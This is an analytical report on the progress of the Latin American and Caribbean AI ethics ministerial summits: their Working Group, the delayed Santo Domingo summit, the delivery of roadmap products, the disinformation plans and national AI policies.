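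Several small countries sharing a centre can make full use of a large machine, which none of them could do alone, and they can split the cost of staff and electricity. But they have to agree on a host, how to share the computing time and what happens if the host's next government loses interest. Governments in the region often change course, so that last risk could deter a finance ministry.

It would probably make more sense to share existing machines first. Governments could reserve a small part of the time on the largest ones, most of which are in Brazil, for researchers from other countries, and create a modest common fund to rent cloud capacity when those machines are full. A committee of scientists could choose the projects, as many supercomputing centres already do. The applications would also show how much demand there is, which governments need to know before they pay for a new regional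 centre.

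## What has been done since the declarations?

By December 2026, the governments had kept the process going for three years, held a third summit and approved a second roadmap. What they did with the first roadmap is less clear, because the Working Group appears to have published little about its work.

### The Working Group and its three chairs

Chile led the Working Group from October 2023 until the Montevideo summit a year later. It is unclear whether Chile called the meeting that the governments wanted in the first half of 2024. The group was at work by August, when governments meeting in Cartagena mentioned in their declaration that a regional roadmap was being prepared. The finished roadmap is the main visible result of Chile's year in charge.

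Uruguay then took over the group's presidency through AGESIC, the digital government agency in the president's office. A resolution of 2 June 2025 described the country as leading and coordinating the group as its president (Presidencia de Uruguay, 2025). The resolution authorised two AGESIC officials to attend a UNESCO forum on AI ethics in Bangkok, with the organisers paying for their flights, hotels and meals and Uruguay adding an allowance of about $307 each.

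In the Montevideo Declaration, the governments also told the group to meet periodically. Muñoz reads the roadmap as requiring the group to check progress every six months. If so, it should have carried out three reviews before the next summit. No minutes, terms of reference or reviews appear to be public. They may well exist, since governments often don't publish such papers, but without them outsiders can't see which products fell behind or why.

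The Dominican Republic took the chair for 2026-2027 at the close of the Santo Domingo summit, according to DiarioDigitalRD's *República Dominicana liderará agenda regional de inteligencia artificial* (2026). The chair has therefore gone each time to the country that had just hosted. This spreads the work around, but a new agency has to learn the job after every summit. The two sponsors, UNESCO and CAF, stay on as the secretariat and probably know the group's history better than most of its members do.

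### A summit nine months late

The delegations in Montevideo unanimously chose the Dominican Republic as the next host, according to Dominican Today's *Dominican Republic to host third AI Ethics Ministerial Summit* (2024). Dominican Today and Diario Digital both reported that 20 countries were present. Both outlets are Dominican and may have relied on the same official, so the matching figures may not be independent confirmation.

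The governments had promised to meet every year. On 15 September 2025, Dominican Today's *Santo Domingo to host regional summit on AI ethics in October 2025* (2025) gave the next summit's dates as 2 and 3 October, almost exactly a year after Montevideo. The summit instead took place on 25 and 26 June 2026, for reasons that are unclear. The host agency, the Government Office of Information and Communication Technologies (OGTIC), changed directors from Bartolomé Pujals to Edgar Batista at some point between the two summits, but there is no evidence that this caused the delay.

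The first roadmap covered only twelve months and expired in October 2025. The ministers who were supposed to review the results and approve new work did not meet until June 2026, so for almost nine months the region had no current programme endorsed by ministers. The Working Group could have used the time to finish late products, since the roadmap let countries agree on longer deadlines.

### What became of the first roadmap's products

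In Santo Domingo, the governments valued the first roadmap's results and said it had enabled progress in developing regional instruments for AI governance, according to the OECD. UNESCO's *Latin America and the Caribbean Consolidate a Regional Roadmap* (2026) presents the earlier declarations as the foundation for the new agenda.

This is weak evidence of delivery because the governments were assessing their own work, which UNESCO had helped to support. "Progress in developing" an instrument could also describe an unfinished draft. Neither the OECD's summary nor SciDev.Net's report on the summit, *Latin America unites on ethical AI roadmap*, identifies any product as finished.

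Of the nine products outside infrastructure, only the disinformation subgroup and the workshops for leaders could have gone ahead without leaving much public record. In the table, "not traced" means no public copy has turned up. "Not known" means only that accounts of the summit don't show whether the product was published, so it may have been.

| Product in the first roadmap | Delivery | Related plan for 2026-2027 |
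|---|---|---|
| 1.1 Map of AI rules | Not traced | None listed |
| 1.2 Method for drafting rules, with annual reports | Not traced | None listed, though UNESCO expects tools of this kind |
| 1.3 Disinformation subgroup | Not known | Regional group of specialists and a playbook |
| 2.1 AI literacy framework | Not known | Possibly an open course |
| 2.2 Workshops for leaders | Not known | None listed |
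| 3.1 Exchange and guide on women in AI | Not known | Open course on gender and AI |
| 3.2 Study of racism in public security | Not known | None listed |
| 4.1 Guide on disasters and the environment | Not known | None listed |
| 4.2 Study of AI's environmental risks | Not known | None listed |

Some work by others comes close to what the roadmap asked for. *Informe de Política Pública 1*, from the Sistemas de Algoritmos Públicos project at the University of the Andes in Colombia, examines AI bills, decrees and other rules across the region. It draws on the project's own database of regulation in Latin America and the Caribbean, and on a 2026 UNESCO paper about approaches to AI law. The database could give a government official much of what they would need from the map in product 1.1, but it should not be counted as the Working Group's map because the university does not present it as such.

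The same caution applies to education. Under the Ministerio de Educación y Cultura's *Acuerdo de Sede*, Uruguay and UNESCO agreed to hold a regional seminar in Montevideo on 11 and 12 December 2025 on the AI skills of teachers and students. Digital Watch's *UNESCO launches regional observatory on AI in education* reports that UNESCO has also started such an observatory, with CAF among its partners. Product 2.1 was meant to be a framework for the whole population, so a seminar for teachers could contribute to it but would not be that framework.

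The second roadmap offers indirect clues about whether the first was carried out. In 2024, the governments planned a subgroup of national institutions to work on disinformation, and in 2026 they agreed to set up a regional group of specialists on the same subject. The subgroup may have met and recommended a more expert group, or it may never have started work, leading the governments to try again with different people. Similarly, the gender course could build on a finished guide or replace one that was never written.

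### What governments agreed in Santo Domingo

More than 20 countries took part in the third summit, according to SciDev.Net. Without a list of the countries, it is impossible to say whether the Caribbean was better represented than before or whether Argentina attended. The governments approved a roadmap for 2026-2027 with the same five lines of action and twelve-month timeframe as the first roadmap. They described it as a move from planning to active implementation.

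Disinformation gets the most detailed treatment. The new group will bring together technical specialists, academics and people from international organisations to monitor disinformation, gather evidence and develop tools for a coordinated response. The roadmap also includes a playbook for responding quickly to incidents. If a fake recording of a candidate spread two days before an election, for example, a playbook could set out for the electoral authority who should examine the recording, who should contact the platforms and what to tell voters while the facts are still uncertain. It would be most useful if officials had practised with it beforehand. Neither the OECD nor SciDev.Net mentions any power for the group to make platforms remove content.

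Luciana Benotti, who works on language models at the National University of Córdoba in Argentina, told SciDev.Net that there is no mathematical way to separate true from false information produced by generative AI. If she is right, the group can't rely on software to settle what is true and will need people who can check claims against other evidence. This makes the choice of specialists sensible, but it also makes the work slow and expensive, especially in countries with frequent elections.

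The two accounts differ slightly on training. The OECD lists one open online course, on the skills needed to take gender into account in AI. SciDev.Net describes an open course on AI skills and, separately, training to bring gender perspectives into public policy. The course would probably reach more people than the guide planned in 2024, but it may not change many policies because officials can ignore it.

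Work and the environment are less well covered. The first roadmap cited an OECD estimate that automation threatened more than 25% of jobs in the region, compared with an average of 14% in OECD member countries. Its response was a literacy framework and workshops for government leaders, which would do little for people who had just lost their jobs. Benotti wants regional coordination on working conditions, because AI is making it harder for graduates to find junior technology jobs and putting more pressure on experienced staff. None of the outputs the OECD lists deals directly with these problems or with AI's use of water and electricity, though the list may be incomplete. The governments did name environmental impact as a challenge for the new roadmap.

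The governments also made the Working Group permanently responsible for monitoring the roadmap, updating its outputs and working with other networks. They again promised to hold annual summits. By early December 2026, more than five of the roadmap's twelve months had passed, and it was unclear whether the specialists' group had met or anyone had drafted the playbook.

### Sovereignty, participation and policy

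Federico Lecumberry, the Uruguayan professor who noticed that "sovereignty" was missing from the Santo Domingo Declaration, still welcomed the agreement. He called regional agreements fundamental because AI is a geopolitical issue, and he thought the disinformation group could be very valuable. He uses "sovereignty" to mean using knowledge generated by and for the region. Lecumberry did not attend the summit, but he sits on the steering committee of Khipu, whose participants had asked in their own 2023 declaration for stronger sovereignty.

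The OECD's summary does not contain the word either, which fits his reading, though a summary could easily leave it out. His point about political direction is fair, but losing the term may matter little in practice, because no funding came with it in Montevideo. A country that gained trained staff and better data from the second roadmap would depend less on foreign suppliers, whatever the declaration called it.

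In a position paper for the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July 2026, Globethics and other civil society contributors asked for cooperation to aim at technological sovereignty through four measurable lines of action: regional computing, independent capacity to audit AI systems, training that keeps talented people in the region, and the use of UNESCO's readiness assessment as a common tool for finding gaps. They also asked for periodic progress reports on government and business cooperation, which would help make up for the Working Group's unpublished reviews.

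On participation, the contributors asked for real access to information, protection against reprisals and the power to request an audit when an AI system poses serious risks. With those rights, an organisation could do much more than speak at a forum. Under the first roadmap, governments had promised only to seek other groups' participation under government leadership.

According to *Bringing Latin America's Voice to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), Globethics organised the preparatory event with UNESCO, the summit's sponsor, and with support from OGTIC, its host. More than 20 organisations joined an online meeting on 19 June, and the groups met in person on 24 June, the day before the summit opened. That left almost no time to influence the declaration, and the paper was meant for the UN anyway. Still, UNESCO and OGTIC helped produce a paper whose requests to governments go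 much further than what the summits have agreed.

Gisselle Burbano, who heads UNESCO's work on AI ethics in Latin America from Montevideo, proposed judging the process less by the number of documents than by "how many countries manage to translate these commitments into concrete public policies". She also expects the second roadmap to produce practical tools for designing and evaluating AI rules.

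This is a better measure than counting guides, because a guide that nobody uses changes nothing. But it is hard to apply, since governments adopt AI policies for many reasons and would have adopted some without any summits. It could also excuse the sponsors too easily. UNESCO and CAF can't make a parliament pass a law, but they can help finish a method for designing AI rules on time, and one was already due under product 1.2.

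### The effect on national policy

The clearest progress since Montevideo is in readiness assessments, which the ministers there wanted for every country. Globethics and the other contributors cite a count by the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a research organisation that ranks countries' AI policies. Between April 2025 and the closing date of its 2026 index, eight countries and territories published their assessments: Antigua and Barbuda, Colombia, Cuba, Curaçao, Ecuador, Jamaica, Paraguay and Peru. Brazil, Chile, Costa Rica, the Dominican Republic, Mexico and Uruguay had already finished theirs. That makes 13 of the region's 33 independent states, plus Curaçao.

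The summits may have encouraged some of this work, since seven of the eight countries had taken part in at least one of the first two. But Antigua and Barbuda also finished its report, and no record shows it at either summit. A readiness report is a diagnosis, and by Burbano's measure it counts only when a government acts on it.

The Dominican Republic came closest to doing so in public. According to *República Dominicana aprobará en los próximos días su Código de Ética* (Fernández, 2026), its government announced at the summit that it would approve a code of ethics for AI by decree within days. The code was meant to regulate how public bodies develop, buy and use AI. If the decree followed, it would be the sort of policy that Burbano has in mind, and the summit would at least have given the government a good occasion to announce it. But the government had only promised the code, and hosting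 a summit on AI ethics is an obvious time to make such a promise.

The Dominican Republic also started further behind than the previous chairs. It scored 5 points in the Center for AI and Digital Policy's index, compared with 10 for Uruguay and 8 for Chile. Any count of new policies should consider these differences, because a first code for public bodies may change more in the Dominican Republic than another strategy would in Uruguay.

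Peru adopted a national AI strategy for 2026-2030 by ministerial resolution. A note on the OECD's page for the *Declaración de Santiago para promover una inteligencia artificial ética* describes the strategy as a strategic instrument to organise and coordinate the state's work. The summits may plausibly have influenced it, since Peru took part in the first two and published its readiness assessment. But Peru had passed its AI law three months before the Santiago summit, which suggests that it did not need the summit process to get started. Without a document that credits the summits, the strategy should count as Peru's own.

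Mexico has moved more slowly. It attended the same two summits and was one of the first countries in the region to finish its assessment. In 2026, President Claudia Sheinbaum raised the need to regulate AI, then postponed the public forums on regulation until 2027, according to Periódico Zócalo's *Aplaza Sheinbaum a 2027 foros para regular la inteligencia artificial en México* (2026). She acknowledged that people disagree about whether humans could lose control of the technology. Mexico's case shows that a government can take part in the regional process, complete the assessment and still be undecided about regulation. The delay does not prove that the summits failed, and consultation may lead to a better law.

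### Overlapping forums and the limits of consensus

The summits also compete with eLAC's AI group for officials' time. According to CEPAL, Uruguay's AGESIC and Chile's science ministry also helped coordinate that group. This may have prevented contradictions between the summits and the eLAC group, but it gave the same small teams two sets of meetings.

Officials had even more meetings to attend after Santo Domingo. Acento's *República Dominicana impulsa una nueva etapa de transformación digital* (2026) reports that Dominican officials joined the Organization of American States and the Inter-American Development Bank at a ministerial meeting on digital government in autumn 2026. Ibero-American ministers met in Madrid on 3 November, and the eLAC countries met in São Paulo a month later. A large ministry can send different people to each meeting, but in a small Caribbean government the same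 official may have to follow all the meetings the country is invited to and then do the work back home.

The Madrid meeting was the first Ibero-American ministerial on digital transformation and AI. Its membership differs from that of the summits by including Spain and Portugal and excluding the English-speaking Caribbean. The governments launched an Alliance for Artificial Intelligence to promote responsible, people-centred AI and to strengthen the region's digital, cultural and linguistic sovereignty. They also issued a Madrid Declaration with thirteen priorities for safe and ethical AI, according to El Día's *Iberoamérica lanza su primera Alianza de IA* (2026). Much of this resembles what the summits had already agreed.

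Even so, Argentina and Paraguay dissociated themselves from the outcome, Diario Libre reported. They may have objected to the new alliance or to something else in the text. A dispute over the word "sovereignty" seems a weaker explanation, both for their objection and for the word's omission in Santo Domingo, because Paraguay had taken part in the Montevideo summit, whose declaration used the term, and Argentina was on the programme there.

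The other governments in Madrid went ahead without them. Governments at the summits could do the same for work that doesn't need every country, such as a shared playbook or a data standard, and let reluctant countries join later. This would be harder for anything that depends on a particular country's money, data or computers.
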